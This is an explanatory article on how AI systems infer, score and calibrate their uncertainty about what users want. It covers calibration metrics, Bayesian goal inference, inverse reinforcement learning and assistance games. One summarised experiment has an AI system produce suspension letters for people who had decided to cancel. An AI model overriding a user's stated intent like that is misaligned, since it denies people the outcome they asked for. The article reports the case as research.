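# How AI systems judge, report and reduce their uncertainty about what people want

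## What does it mean to be calibrated about what a person wants?

An AI system that carries out requests has to infer what the person wants, because most requests fit more than one outcome. Suppose a user asks an assistant that can change files on their computer to "clear out the old files in the project folder". The user may want the old files moved to an archive, where they remain available, or deleted. The assistant uses the wording and any context it has to estimate a 70% probability that the user wants archiving and a 30% probability that they want deletion.

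A person's *intention* is what they want a system to bring about when they make a request. "Archive them" and "delete them" are two *readings* of the request, or possible interpretations of that intention. The 70/30 split is the system's *belief*, a probability distribution over the readings. The system's confidence is the probability of the reading it ranks highest, here 70%. *Calibration* is how closely such probabilities match how often the readings turn out to be right. Across many requests where a calibrated system is 70% confident, its highest-ranked reading is correct 70% of the time.

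Philosophers often use "intention" more narrowly. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) use Michael Bratman's distinction between a desire, which a person still weighs against other desires, and an intention, which settles what the person will do. They reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and found that the designs almost never separate the two. It is more practical to start from the looser sense, because a user who vaguely wishes the folder were tidier can type the same sentence as one who has resolved to delete last year's drafts.

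### Scoring a belief

No single request can show whether a system is calibrated. If this user meant deletion, the assistant's best reading was wrong, but a system that is right 70% of the time has to be wrong the other 30%, and this may have been one of those times. The test needs a population of requests. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

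$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

They had image and document classifiers in mind. For requests, $\hat{Y}$ is the system's best reading, $Y$ is the true intention and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence. With finitely many requests nobody can check this for every value of $p$, so the usual procedure groups the requests into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct readings. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of requests in each bin:

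$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose an assistant interprets 100 requests, and the users later confirm what they meant. The assistant is 90% confident in each of 60 interpretations and gets 45 (75%) right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. It is 60% confident in each of the other 40 and gets 22 (55%) right, so the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the requests gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The assistant is overconfident in both groups, but you can't tell that from the ECE alone because it ignores the sign of each gap.

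A low ECE is easy to achieve. The assistant was right on 67 of the 100 requests, so a system that made the same readings and gave each one 67% confidence would have an ECE of exactly zero. But its confidence scores would lack *discrimination*, the ability to separate right readings from wrong ones, so they wouldn't show which 33 were wrong. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

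In the example, 67 right readings and 33 wrong ones make 2,211 pairs. The right reading has the higher confidence in 45 × 18 = 810 of them and the lower in 22 × 15 = 330. The other 1,071 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.61. Every pair is a tie for the system that always reports 67%.

A third system also makes the same readings, but reports 75% where the original reported 90%, and 55% where the original reported 60%. The table's last column gives the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better.

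| Confidence the system reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 requests, 60% on 40 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.226 |
| 67% on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.221 |
| 75% on the same 60, 55% on the same 40 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.212 |

Correcting the numbers fixed the calibration but did not change the discrimination, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. The Brier score reflects both properties and correctly rates the third system best. But it also rates the uninformative system slightly better than the overconfident one, so a single score can hide what went wrong.

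These numbers matter because a system uses its confidence to decide what to do next. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program that estimated the probability that a user reading a message would want to open the calendar or schedule an appointment. LookOut did nothing if that probability was below a lower threshold, went ahead if it was above an upper threshold, and asked the user if it was in between. With an upper threshold of 85%, the file assistant would act on 60 of the 100 requests without asking. Its stated confidence implies that it would misread 6 of them, but it would misread 15. If it had reported 75% confidence on those 60, it would have asked first.

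Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration, because AUROC ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. This seems too hasty for an assistant that can ask questions. A system that reports 67% every time is calibrated if it is right 67% of the time, but any confidence threshold for asking would make it ask about everything or nothing.

### What the 70/30 might mean

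The same belief can arise from three quite different situations, and the numbers do not tell them apart.

In the simplest case, the request is ambiguous. The user knows exactly what they want, but their words fit two things, so a one-word reply would settle which they meant. This ambiguity is at least visible, since both readings of "clear out" are in the sentence. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) contrasts it with underspecification, where the problem is clear but a fact needed to solve it is missing. "Delete everything from before the contract ended" is underspecified if the assistant has no record of when the contract ended, even though it may understand perfectly well what the user wants.

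A language model's output probabilities run these together. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that the probability of an output $y$ given a conversation $x$ averages over the tasks $t$ that the user may have in mind. For a finite list of tasks that gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x).$$

A low value can mean doubt about what the task is, or doubt about the right way to do a clear task. Only the factor $P(t \mid x)$ is a belief about the person.

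Alternatively, the assistant may have too little evidence about this particular user, and the 70% may reflect what people in general mean by the phrase. Suppose 70% of users always want archiving and 30% always want deletion. An assistant that assigns 70/30 to everybody is perfectly calibrated across the population, but it misreads the same 30% of users on every request, and its calibration score doesn't show this. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, similarly argue that a home assistant should treat two equally probable predictions differently if one rests on a long record of the individual and the other on group averages. It might adjust the lights itself if it has the record, but only suggest the change if it doesn't. They haven't tested this proposal experimentally, but the statistical point holds without an experiment.

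The user may also not have decided. They want the folder dealt with but have never considered whether the old drafts might be useful again. The system's belief about their preference then has no fact to match yet, and if it asks "archive or delete?", the user may not answer or may make up an answer on the spot. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested how common this is with 25 people on an imaginary shopping trip for a sweater. Participants were asked about ten features, such as neckline or material, and for each one could either answer or ask for examples or a technical explanation. Every participant asked for help on at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples, and in 75% after an explanation. The study counted any non-empty reply as a preference, so it shows that people could answer once they had help, but not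 how firmly they held their answers. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) builds the same idea into a formal model of conversation. For example, a user who asks for a poem about "an animal" sees a draft about a dog and realises that they wanted a poem about a pet.

Ram and colleagues add the case of a user who leaves a detail open because any reasonable choice would do, which is easy to mistake for indecision. If the user only wants an uncluttered folder, archiving and deletion both satisfy the request, and an evaluation that recognises only one correct reading will mark a good result as an error.

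Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into *epistemic* uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which it would not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense classify ambiguous input as aleatoric and recommend that a system abstain in such cases. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division breaks down in conversation. The ambiguity of "clear out" is irreducible if the system has only the user's message, but it is among the easiest kinds of uncertainty to remove if the system can ask. Kirchhof and colleagues seem to be right about systems that talk to their users. The useful question is whether a reply from the user, a longer record of their choices, or help in making up their mind would reduce the uncertainty. Sometimes nothing would reduce it. An and colleagues note that a person may have no stable preference, in which case an assistant that keeps asking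 only annoys them.

### Checking against the true intention

The worked example assumed that users confirmed what they had meant, but in practice this confirmation is hard to get. An evaluator can test calibration on factual questions by comparing the answers with an answer key. Only the user can confirm what they meant, however, and the logs of a deployed system typically contain just the request and what followed.

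Other people can read a request and label what the user meant, but their labels may not match what the user intended. *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood* (2020), a study of discussions on Facebook, surveyed the people who wrote the comments, on the principle that outside annotators can report how a comment comes across but only its writer knows what they intended. The difference appears to be large. *iSarcasm* (2019) collected tweets that their writers had labelled as sarcastic or not, then had three outsiders label each tweet in a test set. By majority vote, the outsiders missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, and 50 of the 111 tweets they labelled sarcastic were sincere. Sarcasm is an unusually hard case, and annotators would presumably do better on requests about file management. Even so, when annotators in *Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines* (2017) sorted logged queries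 into just three kinds of purpose, their agreement was only fair (a Fleiss kappa of 0.375, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). A system scored against labels like these could be well calibrated about how requests come across to outsiders but badly calibrated about what users want.

Asking the user is better, but the answer depends on when the user is asked. People revise their intentions within a conversation, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that their larger goals also shift over months, which undermines evaluations that assume a fixed goal. Suppose that on Monday a user wants some files archived, but by Friday would rather delete them. A belief the AI formed on Monday should be scored against what the user wanted on Monday. An evaluator who asks the user on Friday will count a correct belief as a mistake.

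The remaining evidence is behaviour, especially whether the user kept the result. Designers can collect this signal without extra effort, but it is weak. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), 60 participants had decided to cancel, but an AI system gave them a letter of suspension instead of a cancellation letter. Fifty-two of them sent a letter, almost the same rate as in the comparison group whose AI system complied, but 45 of the 52 sent the suspension. A log of completed tasks would have shown a success rate of 87%. The researchers asked about participants' final intent only after the letters had been sent, so some participants may have changed their minds and others may not have understood the difference. A designer could not distinguish these cases from the log either.

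Inattention explains only part of this. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) kept AI suggestions they only loosely agreed with because that was easiest. In a follow-up study with 669 writers, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that people kept endorsing AI-edited text as their own view even after an explicit warning that the editing might distort it in ways they would dislike. What people later say about their choices can also be wrong. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* recounts an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed in only 13% of the swapped trials. In most of the others, they explained why they had picked the face they had turned down.

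Counting whatever users keep as correct can make an overconfident assistant look too cautious, which is worse than adding noise to its calibration score. In the example of 100 requests, suppose users keep two out of three misread results without complaint. If the designer counts these as correct, 55 of the 60 readings at 90% confidence now look right (92%), as do 34 of the 40 at 60% confidence (85%). The ECE is still 0.11, but accuracy now appears to be higher than confidence in both groups, when it is actually lower. A designer who trusted these figures would raise the assistant's confidence.

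Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the goal in advance. Saracay and colleagues, for instance, also built a benchmark around simulated shoppers, each with a target item that the agent under test has to find, so there is no dispute about whether the agent found it. The resulting score describes confidence about simulated people, and it applies to real people only to the extent that the simulated ones behave like them.

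## How does a system turn words and actions into probabilities over goals?

The file assistant's 70/30 belief has to come from what the user says and does, and the standard way to get it is Bayes' rule. The system starts with a belief over a list of possible intentions, which formal work usually calls *goals*. It also needs a *user model*, an assumption about how likely a person with a given goal is to say or do each thing. When the system observes some word or action $u$, it updates the probability of every goal $g$:

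$$P(g \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The system's new belief in a goal is proportional to its old belief times the probability of the observation if the person has that goal. Dividing by the sum of these products over all goals makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the user types the request and then checks how much room the archive has. According to the assistant's user model, someone who wants archiving would do this 40% of the time, and someone who wants deletion 10% of the time. The assistant multiplies its earlier probability for each goal by these likelihoods, which gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for archiving and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for deletion. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 90% and 10%. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so 4% and 1% would give the same result. The assistant can repeat the calculation with each new observation,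 starting from its latest belief.

The arithmetic is easy. The user model is the hard part, because nobody has a table of what people with each goal do next.

### The Boltzmann model

A common solution is to assume that people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goals. The Boltzmann model, which borrows its form from statistical physics, makes this precise:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, V_g(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, V_g(a'))}$$

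Here $V_g(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to someone with goal $g$, and β is the *rationality parameter*. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) describes β as how diligently the system expects the person to pursue their reward. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so the system learns nothing about the goal by watching. As β grows, the modeled person comes closer to always taking the best action.

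Suppose a person is heading for either A or B, and the system initially gives each goal probability 1/2. Each step has value 1 for the goal it approaches and 0 for the other. Someone who wants A steps towards A with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+1)$, while someone who wants B does so with probability $1/(e^\beta+1)$. Each step towards A therefore multiplies the odds that the person wants A by $e^\beta$, and three steps multiply them by $e^{3\beta}$.

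| β | Chance that a person steps towards their own goal | Odds on A after three steps towards it | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 1 | 73% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 403 to 1 | 99.8% |

The behaviour is the same in every row, so the differences in confidence come entirely from what the system assumes about people. With an action threshold of 85%, a system that assumed β = 0.3 would still ask the person where they were going, while one that assumed β = 1 would go ahead without asking. If the assumed β is too high, the system will be more confident than the behaviour justifies.

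β has meaning only relative to the scale of the values, so human beings have no single "true" β. Doubling every $V_g(a)$ has exactly the same effect as doubling β. Liu and colleagues fitted β = 1.05 to people's choices about which task to do next in a pilot experiment. That figure depends on their task and their way of measuring value, so a designer couldn't reuse it for an assistant that manages files.

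Their main experiment tested goal inference with real people. Participants moved an avatar around a screen to complete five or six tasks with a robot partner, and some tasks needed both of them to be present. The robot used a Boltzmann model based on distance to infer from the avatar's motion which task the person was heading for, and changed its own plan before they arrived. Teams with this robot finished faster than teams whose robot replanned only after the person had reached a task, and participants preferred it. Wrong predictions made these teams somewhat slower than teams whose robot had direct access to the person's choice, but they were still faster than teams whose robot waited. However, the robot always acted on the goal it ranked highest, so the experiment is good evidence for the ranking but gives very little evidence about whether the probabilities were right.

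### Inferring what people value

In a game with marked destinations, a designer can calculate value from distance. But usually the system has to work out what the person values from their behaviour, a problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the behaviour to the reward function.

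Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour, including one for the realistic case where the observer has only a finite sample of behaviour. All three face a problem they call degeneracy, which means that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring rewards that separate the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This heuristic produces an answer but doesn't indicate how many other rewards would have fitted.

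Observing for longer does not solve the problem. A user who archives every old file may value the drafts, fear deleting the wrong thing, or be following a company rule, and these explanations predict the same behaviour until the archive is full. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Their solution is for problems with entropy regularization, where the best behaviour is partly random. Randomness helps because if someone always takes the better of two options, you learn which one they prefer but not how strongly. Under the Boltzmann model, the ratio in which they choose the two options depends on the difference in value, so a long record of imperfect choices also gives evidence of how strong the preference is.

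In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir responded to the ambiguity by keeping all the candidate rewards and assigning each a probability. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they start with a prior over reward functions and treat each action as evidence. The likelihood of an action is an exponential function of its long-run value times a parameter for confidence in the person's ability to choose well, which is equivalent to β. They assume that the person is trying to collect reward rather than exploring, and that the person's way of choosing doesn't change over time. These assumptions let the system multiply the probabilities of the individual actions, as in the three-step example. A user who is trying out features, or who changes their mind halfway through, violates these assumptions.

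Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the behaviour is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a prior in which most states have little reward. They argue that this reward can be a poor summary of the distribution, which typically has several peaks. If a system must act without learning more, the policy that loses the least on average is the one that is optimal for the distribution's mean reward. In tests on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their Bayesian method recovered the reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's and lost less value when acting on it. The tests used two kinds of imperfect software agent in place of people.

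Cognitive scientists arrived at nearly the same equations by asking how people work out each other's goals. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum propose that an observer assumes others plan more or less rationally, and reasons backwards from their actions to the goals that would have produced them. Later versions of the model match human judgement closely. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2024), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues applied inverse planning to teams that move around a grid and give each other instructions, and found a correlation of 0.96 between the model's inferences and those of human observers.

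This correlation with people's judgments is a reason to think that inverse planning models human observers well. It is weaker evidence that the inferences are correct, since observers can be wrong about what someone wants. It is also little evidence of calibration. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model whose probabilities were consistently more extreme than people's could still correlate with them very well.

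### When the person knows that the system is learning

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person simply does a task while the system watches. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this assumption rules out teaching. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a bad way to teach a robot to do it, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are or what to do when something goes wrong.

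Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed what is now called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on parameters θ that only the human observes. Both know the prior distribution over θ. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and observe each other's action. The robot has no separate goal. If it watches someone's morning routine, it should learn that the person wants coffee, without acquiring a goal of getting coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot can forget the rest of the history.

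In their example, a person wants some mix of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at first. The person first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. The best immediate action is to make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes people always take the best immediate action would infer that θ is below 0.5, act on the average value of 0.25, and make 90 staples. These are worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9 to the person, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. So the person does better to make one of each, losing 0.02 now but gaining 4.1 later. In the optimal solution, they do this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55).

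People who want the system to understand them therefore have a reason to depart from its user model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to do this. In simulations where a person steers a robot around a grid, demonstrations chosen to be informative worked better than those that simply collected the most reward, over 500 random reward settings. Having the robot assume an intermediate level of rationality in the person worked best. If it assumed near-perfect rationality, many different rewards implied the same path, and the person had no way to signal which one was theirs.

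Solving these games exactly takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human already knows the reward to cut the complexity by an exponential factor. It also relaxes the requirement that the human be rational. In the larger games that could then be solved, the human teaches and the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching. But the human in these solutions is an ideal player who knows how the robot learns. A real user who misunderstands how the system learns could teach it the wrong thing.

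### Evidence and goals in words

Giving an instruction is another action that someone takes because it serves their goal, so Bayes' rule applies to it unchanged. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) treats orders, physical corrections and even the objective that a designer writes for a robot as evidence of what the person wants. An order can be incomplete, however. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* attributes the ambiguity of real instructions to speakers who assume that the listener already knows enough about their goals.

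In Ying and colleagues' method for combining words and actions, the system gives each goal a starting weight equal to its prior probability times the probability of the instruction under that goal. After each action, the system multiplies each goal's weight by the probability of that action under that goal, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The inference settled faster and with less uncertainty when the system had an instruction as well as actions than when it had actions alone.

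To infer a goal from words, a system needs the probability of a sentence given each possible goal. A formula based on distance can't provide this, but a language model can, because it assigns a probability to any string of text. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that uses a language model this way. For each goal, CLIPS computes a joint plan for the person and itself, with some randomness from the Boltzmann model. It picks out the salient actions in the plan and turns them into short commands, such as "hand over key 1". A language model then estimates how likely the person's actual words are as a phrasing of each command. These estimates form one part of CLIPS's user model, and CLIPS infers the goal by applying Bayes' rule to that model rather than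 by asking the language model what the person wants.

CLIPS also puts a prior over β instead of fixing one value. In the three-step example, a system that initially considers β = 0.3 and β = 2 equally likely ends up 92% confident in A. It would be 71% confident if it were sure that β = 0.3, and 99.8% if it were sure that β = 2. The three steps also raise its estimate of the person's β, since someone with a high β is more likely to take three steps in the same direction.

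CLIPS updates only on what the person does, even though the history also includes the assistant's own actions. If it treated those actions as evidence, an assistant that had not moved yet could wrongly infer that the person must have a goal that needs no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on 30 problems in a grid of locked doors, where the person wants one of four gems, and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household. In one grid problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and their movements show which one they need. The table gives the average probability each version assigned to the true goal.

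| Evidence the system uses | Doors and gems | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so actions alone were almost useless in the first setting, but they added a lot once the system had an instruction to interpret. It is unclear how much they would add elsewhere, because the researchers wrote the problems to vary what the words and the actions reveal.

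A hundred people also judged the gem problems, and their average ratings correlated with CLIPS's inferences at 0.93. On average, they gave the true goal a probability of 0.67, so a system that copied them perfectly would have been less accurate than CLIPS. These figures don't measure calibration.

CLIPS can also help without knowing which goal the person has. When the person asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it chooses the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem, because it minimises the expected cost over all the goals that remain possible. But it cannot ask which gem the person wants. It also has to enumerate every goal, plan and command, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this will not work when there are many of them.

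Most requests to an assistant don't come with a list of possible goals, as the gem example did. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024), a language model therefore writes the goals as ordinary sentences and revises the list during the conversation. After each reply from the user, a language model role-plays a person with each goal in turn, and the system records how probable the reply was under that role. If the list contains "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", the reply "I'd like something sweet" favours cocoa. The probabilities of successive words multiply, as those of the steps towards A did. If each of 20 words is only 1.2 times as likely under one goal as under another, the odds shift by a factor of 38.

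Under Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1, so a goal that fits the evidence poorly can still get 90% if the others fit worse. Ma and colleagues handle this by adding an "Unspecified Goal" to the list, for which the language model role-plays a person without any stated goal. "I'd like something refreshing" is more probable from that person than from someone who wants cocoa or noodles. When the unspecified goal is the most probable, the system prompts a language model to propose new goals. It also drops goals that have ranked last for several rounds.

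They first tested the inference step alone on multiple-choice questions, using four rewordings of each of the five options as the goals. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ranked a rewording of the correct option highest 94.4% of the time, or 93.2% with the unspecified entry added. A 70-billion-parameter model did worse, at 88.3% and 86.4%. Since the text being scored was the correct option itself, this mostly tests whether a model can recognise a paraphrase.

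Ma and colleagues ran a more informative test of the whole system, with ten simulated grocery shoppers and five simulated users of a household robot. Human raters scored its results significantly higher than those of a version that kept the list of goals but had a language model name the most likely one, so computing the probabilities helped, given a list. But the raters saw no significant improvement over a version that had no list and acted directly on the conversation. A language model acting as judge preferred the full system to that version for groceries, but not for the robot.

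The study had only 13 raters in one setting, 19 in the other, and a single run for each simulated user, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. An explicit probability is most useful for deciding whether to ask the user a question, but the study couldn't measure that benefit because the system asked one in every round, regardless of how confident it was.

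## Why do these probabilities come out too confident?

A goal missing from the system's list starts with zero probability and stays there however much data the system sees, because zero times any likelihood is zero. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of Bayesian statistics, a large sample overrides a poor prior only if the prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of the true value.

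In the earlier example, a person walks towards A or B, with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities. This time the person wants to reach C, which isn't on the system's list of possible destinations. C lies between the other two but nearer to A, so 60% of the person's steps approach A and 40% approach B. Each step towards A multiplies the odds on A by about 2.7, and each step towards B divides them by the same factor.

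| Steps so far | Towards A | Towards B | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 88% |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 98.2% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 99.995% |

The person never wanted A. The system becomes certain of it because A's predictions are less wrong than B's. Someone heading for A would approach it on 73% of steps, and someone heading for B would do so on only 27%. The observed 60% is closer to 73%. Statisticians measure this kind of error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of each action, $P_0(a)$, and the ones that a goal predicts:

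$$D(P_0 \,\|\, P_g) = \sum_a P_0(a)\,\ln\frac{P_0(a)}{P(a \mid g)}$$

The divergence is 0.04 for A and 0.24 for B. On average, each step raises the log odds on A by the difference, 0.20. Only the difference matters, so two goals that both fit badly can produce the same certainty as two that fit fairly well.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a general version of this result. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the system's assumptions about people and how people behave, such as a missing goal. Under suitable conditions, the belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. But *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* constructs a case where the belief never settles on the closest hypothesis, even though that hypothesis had substantial prior probability. And if several hypotheses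 are equally close, the belief can alternate between them forever, as *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) notes.

Even when A and B are tied, the system usually becomes confident in one of them. If C were exactly midway between A and B, the person would approach each on half of their steps. After 100 steps, there would be a 76% chance that the system was more than 98% sure of one or the other. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect, in which a naive Bayesian can become strongly convinced that one of two equally bad hypotheses is better.

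A Bayesian system can report a set of values that should contain the true one 95% of the time. If the system's model is misspecified, the actual rate can be arbitrarily far from 95%, according to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020).

### How the user model goes wrong

A system can be overconfident even if its list of goals is complete, for example because it assumes too high a β. If people behave as β = 0.3 predicts, 29% of those who take three steps towards A want B, but a system that assumes β = 1 expects only 5% of them to want B.

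One solution is to estimate β from behaviour instead of assuming it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this on simulated people with known biases, comparing a system that assumed β = 1, one that fitted β first, and one that knew the true bias. Fitting β helped with some biases. It made little difference for overly optimistic people, and the system's decisions got worse as the optimism increased. This is plausible because a bias pushes someone's choices in a consistent direction, and β describes only how random those choices are. Lowering β makes the system learn more slowly from a biased person, but it may still learn the wrong thing.

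The system can also be wrong about which options people have. The Boltzmann formula compares the chosen action with every alternative the system believes was available. If a user archives a file in a program whose delete command is hidden in a submenu, a system that knows about the command will count the choice as evidence that the user prefers archiving. But if the user never found the command, archiving was their only option. They would have chosen it with probability 1 whatever their goal, so the choice is not evidence of which goal they have.

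Another mistake is counting the same evidence several times. Multiplying the likelihoods of three steps assumes that the person made a fresh decision at each one. If they picked a route at the start and then followed it, the three steps reflect a single decision, and the belief in A should be closer to 73% than to 95%. Habits cause the same problem over longer periods. If a user always writes "clear out" when they mean "archive", ten uses of the phrase are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

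*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers a user model that allows for such regularities. It assigns probabilities to whole policies, or ways of behaving across situations, rather than treating each action separately. A system can then adapt within a short episode to someone who errs in a consistent way. This model predicted human behaviour better than the ordinary Boltzmann model, but the researchers left its use for inferring goals to future work.

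People also do things by accident. Suppose an assistant is 97% sure that a user wants to archive a file, and the user hits the wrong one of two neighbouring buttons 5% of the time. If the user clicks "delete", an assistant that treats every click as intended becomes certain that the user wants deletion. If it allows for slips, it compares 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0485 for archiving with 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285 for deletion, and still gives archiving a 63% probability. A second click on "delete" reduces this to 8% if slips are independent of each other.

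*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies this problem in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Noise flips each intended move with probability ε. In the simplest case, a player should read a single defection as an accident only if it was more than 1 − ε sure beforehand that the other player meant to cooperate. The file assistant met the same condition, because its 97% confidence exceeded the 95% threshold.

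Observing more rounds makes accidents easier to recognise, but it also gives the other player more time to change their mind. If a player who intends to cooperate has a 90% chance of keeping that intention each round, they have only a 48% chance of keeping it for seven rounds.

Mahadew and Shock compared an agent that inferred the intention behind each move with one that took the moves at face value. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, the agent that inferred intentions did better until the noise reached 25%, where the two performed about equally. When two agents that inferred intentions played each other, they cooperated more than the simpler agents at 5% noise, but between 10% and 15% noise their rate of mutual cooperation fell to 25% and they scored worse. Once one agent retaliates for an accident, it really does have a hostile intention, and the other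 correctly infers it.

These figures are averages over 30 runs of 5,000 rounds, so the pattern probably isn't due to a few unusual games. But the opponents were all software, and the researchers told the agents the exact noise rate. An assistant would have to estimate how often its user makes mistakes, and it could be overconfident about that estimate too.

### Why watching people cannot fix the user model

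A system could correct for people's biases if it knew them, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it cannot learn them from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Even if the system knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces exactly that behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

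In the walking example, for instance, someone who wants A and has β = 1 steps towards A 73% of the time, and so does someone who wants B and has β = −1, meaning they tend to choose the worse action. If the system starts by giving these two possibilities equal probability, its probability that the person wants A stays at 50% however long it watches.

Not knowing how rational a person is creates a worse ambiguity than the one Ng and Russell found in optimal behaviour. Watching someone act optimally in enough different environments can resolve much of the ambiguity Ng and Russell found, but it doesn't help with this one. Whatever the system does on the person's behalf, there is a reward function for which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

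A system that prefers simple explanations of a person's behavior may still choose an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and some absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by fixed rules. Another is that they want exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the sensible explanation is more complex than these because it has to include detailed facts about human biases. The sensible explanation is also about as simple as its opposite, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and always chooses badly.

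People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't learn from observation. A designer has to supply similar assumptions. One is that β is positive, which excludes people who reliably choose the worst option.

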